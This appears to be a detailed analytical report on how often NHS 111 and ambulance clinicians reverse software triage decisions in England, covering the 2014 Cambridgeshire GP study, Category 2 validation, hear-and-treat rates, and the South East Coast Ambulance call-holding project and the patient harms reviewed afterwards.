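An analyst can calculate the national reversal rate for ETC dispositions (E29/E27) from the counts in the monthly data file. NHS England's short note for June 2026 gives only the share of all triaged calls that ended with advice to attend an ETC. That share was 15.0%, up from 14.0% a year earlier, even though NHS England had raised the coverage standard in April and more checking should lower the share if nothing else changes. The rise is poor evidence that clinicians became less willing to reverse the advice, because it could have other causes. Clinicians also move some ambulance callers to an ETC, and the ambulance share fell from 11.9% to 11.5% over the same year. The software may also have sent more people to an ETC in the first place.

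NHS England normally wants providers to report only the outcome after the CAS has assessed the caller. If the case goes to a CAS outside the area, however, the provider may report the original NHS 111 outcome. The final shares in the national figures might therefore count a caller as sent to an ETC even if a clinician at that CAS sent them to a GP instead.

Providers do not always publish a rate either. HUC runs NHS 111 and clinical assessment services in the East and South West of England. According to its *Quality Account 2025-26* (2026), staff audited triage accuracy and clinical decision-making during the year, but the chapter on NHS 111 gives no reversal rate. In January 2026 an MP asked for a recent assessment of whether NHS 111 sends patients to the right place. The minister replied that NHS England had completed a review of the service, but gave no figures (Smyth, *NHS 111*, 2026).

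DHU Healthcare (2025), an urgent care provider, reported 197 calls to its navigation hub in Derbyshire during an awareness campaign in August 2025. In 160 cases (81%), the patient got care somewhere other than a hospital. The callers were ambulance crews, who were already with the patient and probably rang mainly when they thought there might be an alternative. NHS 111 clinicians get callers whom nobody has examined, so the 81% is not a measure of how often they reverse advice to attend an emergency department.

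### The Cambridgeshire and Peterborough study

In *Potential for advice from doctors to reduce the number of patients referred* (2015), Anderson and Roland tested what happened when an experienced GP rang back callers whom the software would have sent to accident and emergency (A&E), the older name for an emergency department. They first measured how often the local service sent people there, which was about one caller an hour for most of the week, but five an hour on weekday evenings and six an hour between 8am and 10pm at weekends.

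From September to December 2014, four GPs took turns working in the call centre during busy periods. The busy periods were 6.30pm to 10pm from Monday to Friday, and 8am to 10pm at weekends and on public holidays. When the software recommended A&E, the call handler told the caller to expect a call from a GP, and to go to A&E if no GP had rung within 30 minutes or if the symptoms got worse.

The GPs could see the patient's medical record in many cases, and they used their clinical judgement to decide what the patient should do. Anderson and Roland included only calls in which the call handler had not consulted a clinical adviser (usually a nurse or paramedic), and they left out ambulance dispositions.

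The GPs reviewed 1,474 callers:

| GP's advice | Callers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A&E | 400 | 27% |
| Go to an out-of-hours GP clinic | 589 | 40% |
| Go to a minor illness and injury unit | 76 | 5% |
| Self-care or some other alternative | 409 | 28% |

The GPs therefore advised 1,074 callers (73%) to do something other than go to A&E. (The paper's cost estimate uses 1,072.) They sent 665 of these callers (62%) to another clinic, so most still had to travel to be seen.

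The 73% is the rate at which GPs disagreed with the software, which may be quite different from the rate at which the software was wrong. Anderson and Roland say they could not assess whether the GPs or the call handlers had made appropriate decisions. They had no information on what happened to the patients afterwards, so they did not know whether the 400 went to A&E, whether the others stayed away, or whether any of the redirected callers had a serious condition that needed a hospital. If a GP had told someone with early appendicitis to rest at home, that caller would have counted towards the 73%, just as someone with a bruise would. Equally, some of the 400 may have waited hours in A&E for advice they could have had by telephone.

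The GPs also knew the software's advice before they rang, because they received only callers it had advised to go to A&E. Local NHS commissioners paid for the GPs' time, and Anderson led their commissioning of NHS 111. The result may still be right, but an independent panel that judged the same calls without knowing the first decision would have been a stronger test.

It is also unclear how many callers the GPs missed. At the rates Anderson and Roland measured beforehand, the service would have sent about 250 people a week to A&E during the GPs' shifts, or more than 4,000 over the four months. The GPs reviewed about a third of that number. Some of the others will have spoken to a clinical adviser, and the new service was still being introduced, but the paper does not report how many callers were eligible. If people who got worse went straight to A&E, as the call handler had told them to,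 the callers left for the GPs were probably less ill than average, which would make the reversal rate higher than if the GPs had reviewed everyone.

The estimated saving was modest. Employing the GPs cost £41,416, or about £28 for each caller they reviewed. Anderson and Roland estimated that A&E departments could have saved £52,528, at £49 for each attendance avoided. The £11,112 difference would disappear if about one in five redirected callers went to A&E anyway. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) found that roughly half that share of callers advised to use self-care or primary care went to A&E. The £11,112 also leaves out the cost of seeing 589 people at the out-of-hours clinic.

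### What NHS England and the BMA said

NHS England did not dispute the numbers. Its spokesperson told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that only around 8% of NHS 111 calls led to advice to attend A&E, and that the proportion sent to emergency services was steady despite rising demand. The spokesperson accepted that more GPs might reduce the pressure on A&E, and used this to argue for investment in primary care. NHS England also called the service "high-quality" in a statement quoted in National Health Executive's *NHS 111 sends more patients than necessary to A&E, study suggests* (2015).

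The 8% is the share of callers NHS 111 sent to A&E, but the study was about how many of those callers a GP would have sent, so the figure does not rebut the criticism. It does limit how much GPs could reduce attendances, as Anderson and Roland also pointed out. NHS 111 sent about 1.16 million people to A&E in the year to November 2014, when total attendances were about 18.3 million a year. Even if GPs everywhere had redirected 73% of these callers, and all of them had followed the advice, attendances would have fallen by less than 5%.

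Charlotte Jones, who led work on NHS 111 for the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, said the study's findings "vindicate" the BMA's view that GPs should have led the triage from the start. She said the BMA had told Andrew Lansley, then health secretary, as much before the launch, and that he had ignored it. The study partly supports the BMA's view, since it shows that GPs would have sent fewer people to A&E. It has no data on outcomes, so it cannot show that patients would have been better off.

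Anderson and Roland were more cautious than the BMA. They asked for more research on cost-effectiveness and did not recommend that GPs take every out-of-hours call, or even check every A&E recommendation. Pulse's headline, *Three-quarters of NHS 111 referrals to A&E are unnecessary*, also overstates the evidence, since nobody had established which referrals were unnecessary.

### Which calls the clinicians get

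The official reversal rate would probably be lower than 73% if the same four GPs made the same decisions in a CAS today. Although a minor injuries unit is not an A&E department, it would probably count as an ETC. The 76 callers sent to one would then have kept an ETC disposition, and the rate would fall to 68%. It would fall further if the figures included calls that a clinician had answered from the start.

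Services also differ in which callers they send for review. In suppliers' notes published by NHS England (2023), one explanation for low ETC coverage was that the service stopped sending these cases to its clinicians during surges in demand. Local agreements and emergency department bookings made by the CAS also reduced the number of cases that clinicians could validate. In later notes (NHS England, 2025), a supplier whose clinicians covered both 999 and NHS 111 said they concentrated on the most beneficial work, such as ambulance validation. If a service stops reviewing ETC cases when demand surges, its reversal rate reflects only quieter periods.

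The reported success rate also depends on which callers are counted. In Greater Manchester, according to Mastercall, clinicians receive the software's ETC cases along with some callers who have same-day primary care dispositions. The software had not advised this second group to attend an emergency department, so a service that reports the share of all its CAS callers who stayed out of hospital will look far more successful than its reversals alone would justify.

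### GPs, nurses and paramedics

Anderson and Roland tested only experienced GPs, so their result may not apply to a modern CAS, with its mix of professions.

It is reasonable to expect GPs to reverse this advice more often, because they know what an out-of-hours GP can manage without a hospital, and the four in the study were free to use their own judgement. A nurse who takes the caller through NHS Pathways again uses the same cautious rules that produced the original advice. Some of the difference therefore comes from the software rather than the profession, and a paramedic who can see the patient's record and is free to depart from the software might decide much as a GP would.

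Individual clinicians also differ. Among other NHS 111 calls, of which clinicians downgraded 74%, whether a call was downgraded depended more on which clinician rang back than on the day or time of the call. During 2025-26, HUC tried to reduce "unwarranted variation" between areas and groups of clinicians in its out-of-hours care.

The national figures do not show whether GPs reverse advice more often than nurses or paramedics do. Providers used to report which kinds of clinician had spoken to callers, but NHS England dropped those items in April 2025. Even before then, at least one supplier did not know the roles of clinicians who worked for other organisations. The old items also counted contacts rather than reversals, so they would not have shown which clinicians changed the advice.

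Using nurses may not be cheaper, either. Anderson and Roland cite a systematic review's conclusion that nurses could safely do work traditionally done by GPs, but that their lower productivity offset the saving on salaries. To compare nurses with GPs, a service would need to know the cost of each successful redirection, including the time spent on callers who still go to hospital.

### Where else callers can go

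A clinician can send a caller to a GP clinic only if one is open and has room. In the 2014 study, out-of-hours clinics took 589 callers, more than half of those redirected. If those clinics had been closed and the GPs had sent all 589 to A&E instead, the reversal rate would have dropped from 73% to 33%, even though the patients and the doctors' view of their symptoms would have been the same. The drop might have been smaller, because some of the 589 could probably have waited for their own GP.

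The GPs worked evenings and weekends, when out-of-hours clinics operate, but not overnight, so their results are weak evidence about overnight calls. On weekday mornings, the alternative to an emergency department is more likely to be the patient's own surgery, which may not have an appointment available.

Staff look for alternatives in the Directory of Services, a database of local services. Some searches find only one or two emergency departments, which are labelled "catch-all" in the directory. NHS England counts these searches. An area with many of them will probably have a low reversal rate, however good its clinicians are.

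A caller with an ETC disposition can also avoid an emergency department without a reversal if the call handler finds a suitable urgent treatment centre in the directory and sends the caller there. NHS England counts these cases separately, so the reversal rate understates how many people with ETC dispositions avoid a major emergency department. An area with many urgent treatment centres may have less need for reversals.

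### From 1,000 dispositions to callers redirected

Suppose the software gives 1,000 callers an ETC disposition. The coverage rate and the reversal rate below are both assumptions.

1. **Coverage, assumed to be 80%.** Clinicians speak to 800 callers. This matches the combined national standard, though coverage of ETC callers alone may be lower.
2. **Reversal, assumed to be 68%.** Clinicians redirect 544 of the 800. This is the 2014 rate, with minor injuries units counted as ETCs.

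Of the 1,000 callers, 456 still have an ETC disposition or have been upgraded to an ambulance. Clinicians have spoken to 256 of them and have not reviewed the other 200. If the 544 redirected callers divide as they did in 2014, about 321 go to a GP clinic and 223 look after themselves or do something else.

At the old standard of 50% coverage, the same reversal rate would redirect 340 callers. If a service reached 80% coverage by hiring clinicians who reversed only 40% of the dispositions they checked (an invented figure), it would redirect 320 callers, 20 fewer than before, despite 300 extra conversations.

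The figure of 544 is probably too high for England today. In June 2026, 15.0% of triaged calls ended with ETC advice. If clinicians had reduced every 1,000 ETC dispositions to 456, the software would initially have sent about a third of all triaged callers to an ETC, or somewhat fewer if clinicians also moved callers there from other dispositions. A third seems implausible, even though ETCs include more than A&E departments, because the Cambridgeshire and Peterborough service sent about 8% of callers to A&E in 2014. The real coverage rate, the real reversal rate or both are therefore likely to be lower than assumed.

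## How often do clinicians reverse a decision to send an ambulance?

In a trial in London and the West Midlands in 1998 and 1999, clinicians decided that about half of the 999 callers they assessed did not need an ambulance. The proportion was also about half in the Category 2 pilots that began in late 2022. Neither scheme covered NHS 111 callers with a Category 3 or 4 disposition, the group that NHS England's 95% target applies to. NHS England collects the counts needed to calculate a rate for that group but does not report the rate in its monthly notes.

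### No ambulance, a slower one or a faster one

A clinician who changes an ambulance disposition can cancel the ambulance or move the patient to a less urgent or more urgent category. These changes have very different consequences for patients, but the official returns do not fully separate them. The table shows how NHS England counts each result for NHS 111 callers, and how its ambulance data rules treat calls that clinicians validate in a 999 control room.

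| Result of validation | NHS 111 callers who started as Category 3 or 4 | 999 control room calls |
|---|---|---|
| No ambulance | E24 | A136 (advice only) and A137 (referred elsewhere) |
| Slower ambulance | no separate item | A138, together with unchanged cases |
| Faster ambulance | E23 | A139 |

For NHS 111 the gap is small. The only slower ambulance response these callers can be given is Category 4 instead of Category 3, and few patients are in Category 4. The gap matters more in control rooms, where clinicians also validate Category 2 calls. At July 2026 response times, a patient whom a clinician moved from Category 2 to Category 3 could expect to wait over an hour longer. The ambulance service would still count that patient in A138, along with patients whose category had not changed.

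For NHS 111, an analyst can calculate both rates from NHS England's monthly data file. E24/E20 is the rate for cancelled ambulances and E23/E20 is the rate for faster ones, where E20 is the number of these callers who spoke to a clinician. The small fall in the ambulance share of all triaged calls over the year to June 2026 is weak evidence of more reversals, because the software may have recommended fewer ambulances before clinicians reviewed the calls, and because the figure includes Category 1 and 2 ambulances, which mostly fall outside the targets.

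### Hear and treat

Ambulance services publish the share of incidents they close by telephone, called "hear and treat", which looks like a reversal rate. It was 20.2% in June 2026, or about 5,500 incidents a day, the highest share on record according to NHS England's *AQI Statistical Note* (2026). *Quarterly National Ambulance Data Report* (Hearnshaw, 2026) counts 1,786,000 hear and treat incidents in the year to June 2026, up from 978,000 in the year to June 2023. Their share of all incidents rose from 12% to 19% over the same period.

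Hear and treat is not a reversal rate, however. The denominator is every incident, including cardiac arrests and other calls that no clinician would try to settle by telephone. The numerator includes Category 5 calls, which were never expected to need an ambulance, and some calls that a call handler closed without a clinician. It also includes patients whom the service told to make their own way to an emergency department or sent there by taxi. But services must leave out callers who cancelled the ambulance themselves and those who got no vehicle only because the service was under too much pressure to send one.

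Ambulances attended about 4,540 less urgent incidents (Categories 3 and 4) a day in June 2026. If all the telephone closures had been in Categories 3, 4 and 5, roughly 55% of the incidents in those categories would have ended without a vehicle. The true share is probably lower, since some of the closed calls were in Category 2.

Rates vary between ambulance services. They ranged from 8.5% to 21.7% in April to August 2025, according to NHS England, which wants services to narrow the range. By June 2026, Hearnshaw found that the three trusts with the highest rates averaged 23% and the three with the lowest averaged 16%. The gap may have closed less than this suggests, because averaging three trusts makes the range look narrower and Hearnshaw excluded the Isle of Wight. A trust with a low rate may have too few clinicians or too few local services to refer people to. It may also serve an area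 where NHS 111 has already redirected most of the callers who could manage without an ambulance.

The weather also affects the rate. June 2026 was the second hottest June on record in England, and on the hottest day hear and treat reached nearly a quarter of all outcomes. Hearnshaw suggests that services kept their ambulances for acute cases and passed milder heat-related problems to clinicians. Many of those patients may have needed only advice. If so, the rate rose because the mix of callers changed, not because clinicians became more willing to cancel ambulances.

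### The 1998 to 1999 trial

*Computer assisted assessment and advice for "non-serious" 999 ambulance service callers* (Dale and colleagues, 2003) provides the best early evidence. The study covered calls to the London and West Midlands ambulance services that call takers had put in Category C, then the label for problems that were neither life-threatening nor serious. All of the callers had dialled 999, and the call takers used older dispatch protocols. NHS 111 and NHS Pathways did not exist yet.

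The trial ran from April 1998 to May 1999 in four-hour sessions between 7am and 11pm. In some sessions, a nurse or paramedic in the control room rang the caller and used a decision-support program to assess the problem and give advice. Calls in the other sessions served as controls. The services still dispatched ambulances under their usual procedures, so the trial measured what the clinicians would have decided, not how many ambulance journeys they prevented.

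There were 635 calls in the assessed group and 611 in the control group. Clinicians judged that 330 of the 635 (52%) did not need an emergency ambulance. About 37% of these patients did not go to an emergency department, compared with 18% of those the clinicians thought did need an ambulance, which gives some support to the clinicians' judgement. But more than 60% of the patients judged not to need an ambulance still went to an emergency department, and hospitals admitted 30 of the 330 (9%).

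Those 30 admissions do not prove that the clinicians were wrong each time. A patient may need a hospital bed but not an ambulance. If Janet's broken ankle needed surgery, for example, a neighbour could drive her in. And because an ambulance was usually on its way regardless, some patients may have gone to hospital only because a crew arrived and offered to take them.

Dale and colleagues (2004) asked a panel of clinicians from several specialties to review the 330 cases for dangerous decisions, in *Safety of telephone consultation for "non-serious" emergency ambulance service patients*. Adequate records existed for 239 cases (72%). A majority of the panel agreed with the original decision in 231 of these (97%). The whole panel then reviewed the other eight, and a majority concluded that two of the patients had needed an ambulance within 14 minutes. The panel did not think that either patient's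 life would have been at risk without one. Transcripts of the two calls suggested that the clinician had given the patient the right advice but then entered the wrong result in the computer.

This suggests that errors are not common, but it can't rule out rare ones. By a standard rule of thumb, if a panel finds no life-threatening mistakes in 239 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 80. Ambulance services now close nearly 1.8 million incidents a year by telephone, so a rate near that would mean roughly 20,000 life-threatening mistakes a year. The 91 cases with inadequate records could also have differed from the rest. Dale and colleagues concluded that telephone advice may be safe for many of these callers, and called for a trial large enough to rule out rare harm.

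In the trial, the decision also depended partly on whether a nurse or a paramedic rang the caller. Nurses were more likely to decide that a caller did not need an ambulance, with an odds ratio of 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.47) after adjusting for the patients' ages and problems, the time of the call and the ambulance service. If paramedics had judged that 50% of a group of callers did not need an ambulance, nurses would have judged that about 56% did not. Dale and colleagues could not tell how much training and professional outlook explained the difference. The odds ratio also does not show which profession was right, since nurses may have been better at identifying patients who could manage without an ambulance or may have been taking more risks.

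NHS England now encourages ambulance services to add nurses and mental health specialists to their control room teams so they can assess a wider range of patients. If the difference between nurses and paramedics persists, following this advice could raise a service's hear and treat rate by a few percentage points, even with the same patients and software.

### Extending validation to Category 2

Ambulance services were already validating Category 3 and 4 calls when NHS England turned to Category 2, a much larger group. Ambulances attended 4.8 million Category 2 incidents in the year to June 2026, half of all incidents and three times the number in Category 3.

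Category 2 includes strokes and heart attacks, but also conditions that range from minor to very serious. NHS England gave burns, diabetes and headaches as examples, according to Pulse's *Some ambulance callers to be told to see their GP instead*. A small burn on the arm might need only a pharmacist, while a severe one needs an ambulance. NHS England identified about 40% of Category 2 calls as suitable for a call from a clinician. This group excluded patients with a suspected stroke or heart attack, who were always to get an immediate response. If the proportion is still about 40%, nearly two million calls a year now qualify.

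The Emergency Call Prioritisation Advisory Group, a national committee, approves the list of Category 2 calls suitable for clinician review. When a service is under severe pressure and has activated its safety plan, NHS England allows clinicians to review other Category 2 calls to keep patients safe.

The London and West Midlands ambulance services tried the scheme first. Clinicians closed nearly half of the calls they validated by giving advice or referring the patient to a service such as a GP, pharmacy or urgent treatment centre. They also moved some patients up to Category 1. NHS England told Pulse that the pilots had raised no safety concerns and had improved response times in December 2022. In February 2023, it asked the other eight ambulance services in mainland England to adopt the approach within a couple of weeks.

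Adoption took longer than that. In July 2023 the *Health Service Journal* reported that NHS England was about to extend the scheme nationally, after a pilot that had cut ambulance journeys by 4% with no adverse incidents. Patient Safety Learning (2023), a charity, summarised the report. Four trusts were then taking part, and they worked in two different ways. London, the South Western service and the East Midlands sent an ambulance as soon as one was free, whether or not a clinician had finished the assessment. The West Midlands had begun to hold some ambulances back for up to 23 minutes to give the clinician time. (Holding back was not a new idea, since South East Coast Ambulance had done it with some NHS 111 cases in 2014 and 2015.)

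Clinicians closed nearly half of the calls they validated but reduced journeys by only 4%, most likely because they did not reach most of the qualifying calls in time. If 40 out of every 100 Category 2 calls qualified and clinicians closed half of those, 20 patients would no longer need an ambulance. If the 4% refers to Category 2 ambulances, about eight completed assessments per 100 calls would produce it, or one in five of the calls that qualified. The summary is inconsistent about the 40%. It gives the figure first as the share of Category 2 calls that three of the trusts validated, and then as the share that were suitable, not all of which were validated before an ambulance arrived. The second version fits the 4% much better. Officials also told the *Health Service Journal* that the benefit could be greater if trusts had more clinicians for the work.

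This affects whether the "nearly half" figure would hold across the whole list of calls. Where dispatchers send ambulances as normal, clinicians finish only the calls for which no ambulance was free nearby or which they chose to ring first. If they started with the patients who seemed least ill, they would reverse a smaller share of decisions as they worked through the rest of the list.

The safety claims also need care, because NHS England was promoting the scheme and neither account reports the number of calls, the number of upgrades or how staff looked for harm. "No adverse incidents" may mean only that nobody reported any. If a patient followed the advice to see a GP and then went to hospital two days later, the control room might never find out. The earlier trial's panel at least checked hospital and GP records. The improvement in response times is also hard to interpret, because many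 other things were changing that December, when Category 2 responses took more than an hour and a half on average.

The 2026/27 specification now requires ambulance services to implement the scheme, currently called "Category 2 streaming", and to have enough clinicians to meet demand. NHS England also lists fuller use of streaming among the ways to reduce variation between services, so some had evidently not fully adopted it three years after the pilots. The maximum hold is 15 minutes in normal conditions, shorter than in the West Midlands pilot, and 40 minutes under extreme pressure, longer than in the pilot.

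The routine statistics do not show whether clinicians still close nearly half of these calls. Since October 2023, services have counted validated Category 2 calls together with Category 3 and 4 calls, and have reported the results by the patient's final category. No item shows how many patients who started in Category 2 had their ambulance cancelled. Comparing the combined rate before and after October 2023 would also be misleading, because the mix of patients changed.

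### England, Wales and Scotland

The share of callers NHS 111 refers to the ambulance service also differs between UK nations. In *NHS Redirect*, Brown and Brady compared average referral rates from August 2020 to June 2023 for NHS 111 in England, NHS 111 Wales and NHS 24, the Scottish equivalent. They report that Wales had a lower rate than most of the UK throughout.

English data give little support to one obvious explanation, which is that the Welsh Ambulance Service runs both 111 and 999 in Wales and so has a good reason not to request too many ambulances from itself. The Association of Ambulance Chief Executives, which represents ambulance services, had suggested in 2020 that joint providers refer fewer callers. Brown and Brady tested this by comparing English ambulance services that also run NHS 111 with other 111 providers. The ambulance services' referral rate was only 0.17% lower.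 Even if that means percentage points, the difference is fewer than two callers in every 1,000.

Brown and Brady also found that validation of ambulance requests works in similar ways across the UK, so they instead credit a workforce that is confident about taking clinical risks, a shared culture across 111 and 999, and live data on ambulance queues and hospital pressure. Staff in Wales referred the smallest share of callers when the 999 service was under the greatest strain. Brown and Brady treat this as a strength, because the staff were balancing the risk to one caller against the risk to everyone already waiting for an ambulance. It could also mean that callers with the same symptoms got different answers depending on how busy the service was.

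They write that they do not want to compare the nations competitively, and that much more research would be needed to establish cause and effect. They also write as insiders of the Welsh service, calling its staff "our people". They measure the share of callers sent to 999 at the end of the process, so a low rate could mean that clinicians reverse many ambulance dispositions or that the first assessment produces few of them. The 999 and 111 services also affect each other. When 999 is overloaded in Wales, its safety plan directs more patients to 111, which changes the mix of people 111 assesses.

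### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The 52% from the trial, the "nearly half" from the Category 2 pilots and the 20.2% for hear and treat should not be combined into a single estimate, because they have different denominators. The first two are shares of the calls that clinicians assessed, and the third is a share of all incidents. The patients also differ, since call takers thought that Category C patients in 1998 did not have serious problems, whereas Category 2 patients have possible emergencies. Clinicians closed about half of the calls in both groups, but this is probably a coincidence, due in part to how staff chose which Category 2 patients to ring.

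Another difficulty is that a patient from NHS 111 can go through validation twice. In an invented example, NHS 111 gives 1,000 callers a Category 3 or 4 disposition. Clinicians in the CAS speak to 950 of them and reverse 380 (40%). The other 620 callers go to the ambulance service, where clinicians validate 200 of them and close 60 (30%). The ambulance service's hear and treat rate for all 620 is just under 10%. In total, 440 of the original 1,000 callers (44%) get no ambulance. Averaging the two reversal rates would give 35%, which is not a meaningful figure for these callers.

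The CAS had already taken out the patients who could most easily do without an ambulance, so the control room's 30% rate does not show that its clinicians were more cautious than those in the CAS. If the CAS became better at taking out these patients, the control room's rate would probably fall even if its clinicians worked just as well as before.

The two sets of records can also show different outcomes for the same person. For example, if the CAS paramedic confirms Janet's ambulance but a control room clinician later sends a taxi to take her to hospital instead, NHS 111 counts a confirmed ambulance and the ambulance service counts an incident closed by telephone.

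Differences in local arrangements also make reversal rates harder to compare. NHS England's *IUCADC Data Quality Statement February 2025* (2025) explains that the North West has no single contract covering both NHS 111 and the CAS. The ambulance service there answers the 111 calls, but its part in the CAS is limited to validation. Its clinicians' reversal rate would therefore come only from callers whose dispositions needed checking, while a CAS elsewhere may also take callers who only need advice. E24/E20 avoids this problem because it counts only callers who started with a Category 3 or 4 disposition. It is therefore the best available measure for comparing NHS 111 areas, if their coverage rates are similar.

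## What happens to patients while they wait for the clinician?

While an ambulance disposition is on hold, nobody is on the way to the patient. The best evidence on whether this harms patients comes from South East Coast Ambulance Service, which held back ambulances for NHS 111 callers in the winter of 2014-15 so that clinicians could ring them first. About two-thirds of these callers kept the same ambulance category after the wait. Reviewers found no case in which the delay clearly harmed a patient and one in which they could not rule out harm, but the trust's records were poor.

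### How the trust held ambulances back

The trust ran the 999 service for Kent, Surrey, Sussex and part of Hampshire, and NHS 111 for most of the same area. In August 2014 it brought three paramedic practitioners, who have extra clinical training, into its control rooms to ring patients whose ambulances were already travelling. Sometimes the crew arrived just as the paramedic was deciding that the patient did not need an ambulance, so managers looked for a way to give the paramedics more time. By December the trust was under severe pressure, with 50% more long delays in handing patients over to hospitals than a year earlier.

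At the time, ambulance services sorted calls into Red and Green. Red 1 was for immediate threats to life, such as cardiac arrest, and Red 2 for other serious conditions, such as strokes and fits. An ambulance was supposed to reach 75% of patients in each Red group within 8 minutes and 95% within 19. Green 2 was for less serious problems, for which local commissioners had set a 30-minute target.

From 20 December, the trust held Red 2 calls from NHS 111 for up to 10 minutes and Green 2 calls for up to 20. Neither group would be considered low acuity today. The closest current equivalent to Red 2 is Category 2, and Green 2 had a 30-minute target, compared with two hours for Category 3 now.

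In *External Investigation into the NHS 111 Call Management Partition*, written for NHS England, Cro and Thomas (2015) described how the queue worked. A paramedic practitioner or a clinical supervisor rang the patient back. The paramedics used their own judgement, while the supervisors went through NHS Pathways again. Ten more paramedics had joined for the project after one day's training, and at least two left because they found the work too stressful. If nobody had rung the patient by the time limit, an alarm sounded and a clinician had to release the call manually, which could take longer if the clinician was talking to someone else. Dispatchers could see the held calls and release them early, but the written procedure said they "will not be expected to dispatch" during the review period.

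The trust told neither the callers nor its own NHS 111 staff about the queue. Call handlers kept telling people that an ambulance was coming. The clinician couldn't get through to some of the sickest patients because call handlers had stayed on the line with them, or to callers who were ringing their families while they waited.

A manager switched the queue off on the weekend of 27 December because there were too many calls to re-assess safely. It was back on within a day, and executives decided to leave it on permanently, although its designers had intended staff to switch it off when there were too few clinicians. The rota had no specialist paramedics on duty between midnight and 4pm on weekdays or between midnight and 8am at weekends, which is more than half the week. At those times, clinical supervisors had to ring patients on top of their normal work.

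### What changed after the wait

*Patient Impact Review* (Carson, 2016) gives the category of each call before and after the hold. Carson, the medical director of West Midlands Ambulance Service, led the review, which regulators had required to determine whether the project had harmed or helped patients.

| Result | Red 2 (9,616 calls) | Green 2 (10,989 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent ambulance | 9 (0.1%) | 80 (0.7%) |
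| Same category | 6,496 (67.6%) | 7,440 (67.7%) |
| Less urgent response | 1,625 (16.9%) | 676 (6.2%) |
| Closed by telephone | 1,486 (15.5%) | 2,793 (25.4%) |

These are not reversal rates, because the unchanged calls include patients whom no clinician rang, and the trust did not know how many there were. Earlier pilots suggested that clinicians could send up to 60% of NHS 111's Green calls elsewhere. The trust's 25% may be lower partly because its clinicians did not get to many of the calls in time. The trust also did not count how many patients had to ring again after it closed their calls.

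The trust's dispatch records contain 10,855 calls from NHS 111 that started as Red 2 and 13,472 that started as Green 2, but these totals are uncertain because some of the calls were duplicates or were cancelled.

### How long patients waited

Carson measured the time from a call's arrival in the 999 control room to a dispatcher alerting an ambulance. The figures below, in minutes and seconds, cover only calls whose category stayed the same, so these patients were delayed without any change in the outcome of their calls.

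| Response target | NHS 111: median | Direct 999: median | NHS 111: slowest quarter, at least | Direct 999: slowest quarter, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 6:09 | 0:55 | 9:52 | 1:28 |
| 30 minutes | 13:31 | 1:10 | 21:24 | 2:30 |

Patients in the same category therefore typically waited about 5 or 12 minutes longer if they had dialled 111 instead of 999. They had also answered NHS 111's questions before this clock started.

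Re-assessment probably added closer to five minutes to the wait for the more urgent group than the two or so that Carson estimated. The median wait for these NHS 111 calls was about seven minutes when specialist paramedics were on duty and 4 minutes 43 seconds when none were, and Carson treated the second figure as the normal wait without the project. But calls were still queued for re-assessment when no specialist paramedic was on duty. Some of the 4 minutes 43 seconds was probably time spent waiting for a clinician who was not there, since direct 999 callers waited a median of 52 seconds in the same hours. A comparison with the months before the project would have settled this, but the trust did not record the initial category of NHS 111 calls until the project began.

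A few patients waited much longer. For 71 of the unchanged Red 2 calls from NHS 111, it took more than 18 minutes to alert an ambulance, and the longest delay was 44 minutes. Carson's team checked the dispatch records of all 71 and found no evidence that the project had harmed these patients. But these records usually end when the ambulance crew hands over or leaves the patient, so they would show little of what happened afterwards.

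### The seven serious incidents

The local commissioners, who paid for the service, searched the trust's incident reports and found 25 linked to the project. Elliott (2015), in *A report and recommendations following a review of a project*, notes that seven of these appeared to be serious incidents, but the trust had identified only two of them. An administrator with no clinical background had been deciding which reports to pass on, and had not been told about the project. Many of the other reports had little to do with the queue, including one about a crew member who had caught flu. Carson suggests that newspaper reports of 25 deaths may have come from these 25 incidents.

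Five of the seven patients died. In one case, NHS 111 sent a call at 1.42am as Red 2 when it should have been Red 1. No clinician rang, and a dispatcher assigned an ambulance only when the 10 minutes had run out. A relative gave CPR alone until the ambulance arrived at 2.17am. Cro and Thomas concluded that a clinician who spoke to the relative would have noticed the call handler's mistake. Carson thought the patient would probably have died anyway.

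Another patient had severe breathing difficulties caused by a blood clot in the lung. The call waited in the queue for six minutes, and in that time an ambulance that had been free went to someone else. The patient's heart stopped 24 minutes after the call reached the control room, and help arrived five minutes later. According to both reviews, the delay was unlikely to have changed the outcome.

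The call-back may have helped a 91-year-old woman in a care home, although she did not survive. A paramedic rang four minutes after the call arrived, realised she needed CPR, and coached the staff until the crew got there six minutes later.

Of the other two patients who died, one was receiving end-of-life care and the other had sepsis. An ambulance crew had seen the patient with sepsis earlier, missed the condition and left the patient at home. NHS 111 then requested another ambulance. Nine minutes into the hold, a supervisor rang back and learned that the patient had died. The reviewers concluded that the project had not affected either patient's outcome.

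The two survivors' calls should not have been in the queue. One was about an eight-day-old baby whose case an NHS 111 clinician had already upgraded to Red 2. The project's rules excluded calls that a clinician had assessed, but this one stayed in the queue for nine minutes. The baby made a full recovery.

The other survivor had symptoms of a stroke. The rules also excluded obvious strokes, but the notes visible on the queue screen did not mention one. The call was held for 11 minutes, nobody rang back, and the ambulance arrived 27 minutes after the call reached the control room. Clot-dissolving drugs can treat some strokes, and they work best when given early.

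The trust said this patient did not get the drugs because the symptoms were already resolving, but the hospital's medical director told Carson it was because a scan had shown too much irreversible damage. Carson's main text says it is impossible to tell whether the 11 minutes made a difference, while an appendix says it is unlikely that they did. This is the only case in which Carson could not rule out that the project caused harm.

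Better exclusion rules might have kept more high-risk patients out of the queue. Cro and Thomas compared the trust's short list of exclusions with London Ambulance Service's rules for reviewing Green calls. London excluded children under two, people aged 75 and over, adults over 55 with back pain, and anyone who had fallen and was still on the floor alone. London's rules would have exempted Janet, who was alone on her kitchen floor with an injured ankle.

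### Why the reviews could not settle the question of harm

Carson found "no evidence of patient harm" but accepted that some might have occurred. This finding offers limited reassurance because the methods most likely to find harm were either dropped or impossible. The original plan included interviews with random samples of patients whose calls had been held. Carson abandoned the interviews after talking to the trust, a regulator and patient groups, partly because more than 300,000 people had called 111 or 999 during the project. That was a poor reason, since only about 20,600 calls had been held and a few hundred interviews would have been informative. The better reasons were that patients might not remember a call from more than a year earlier and that the interviews might distress bereaved families.

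Carson also could not compare death rates, because ambulance trusts do not routinely learn which of their patients die. The review relied instead on records, complaints, staff, MPs and patient groups. But callers had not known they were in a queue, so someone whose ambulance came late would have had no reason to blame the policy before it became public in the autumn of 2015, and might not have connected the two even then.

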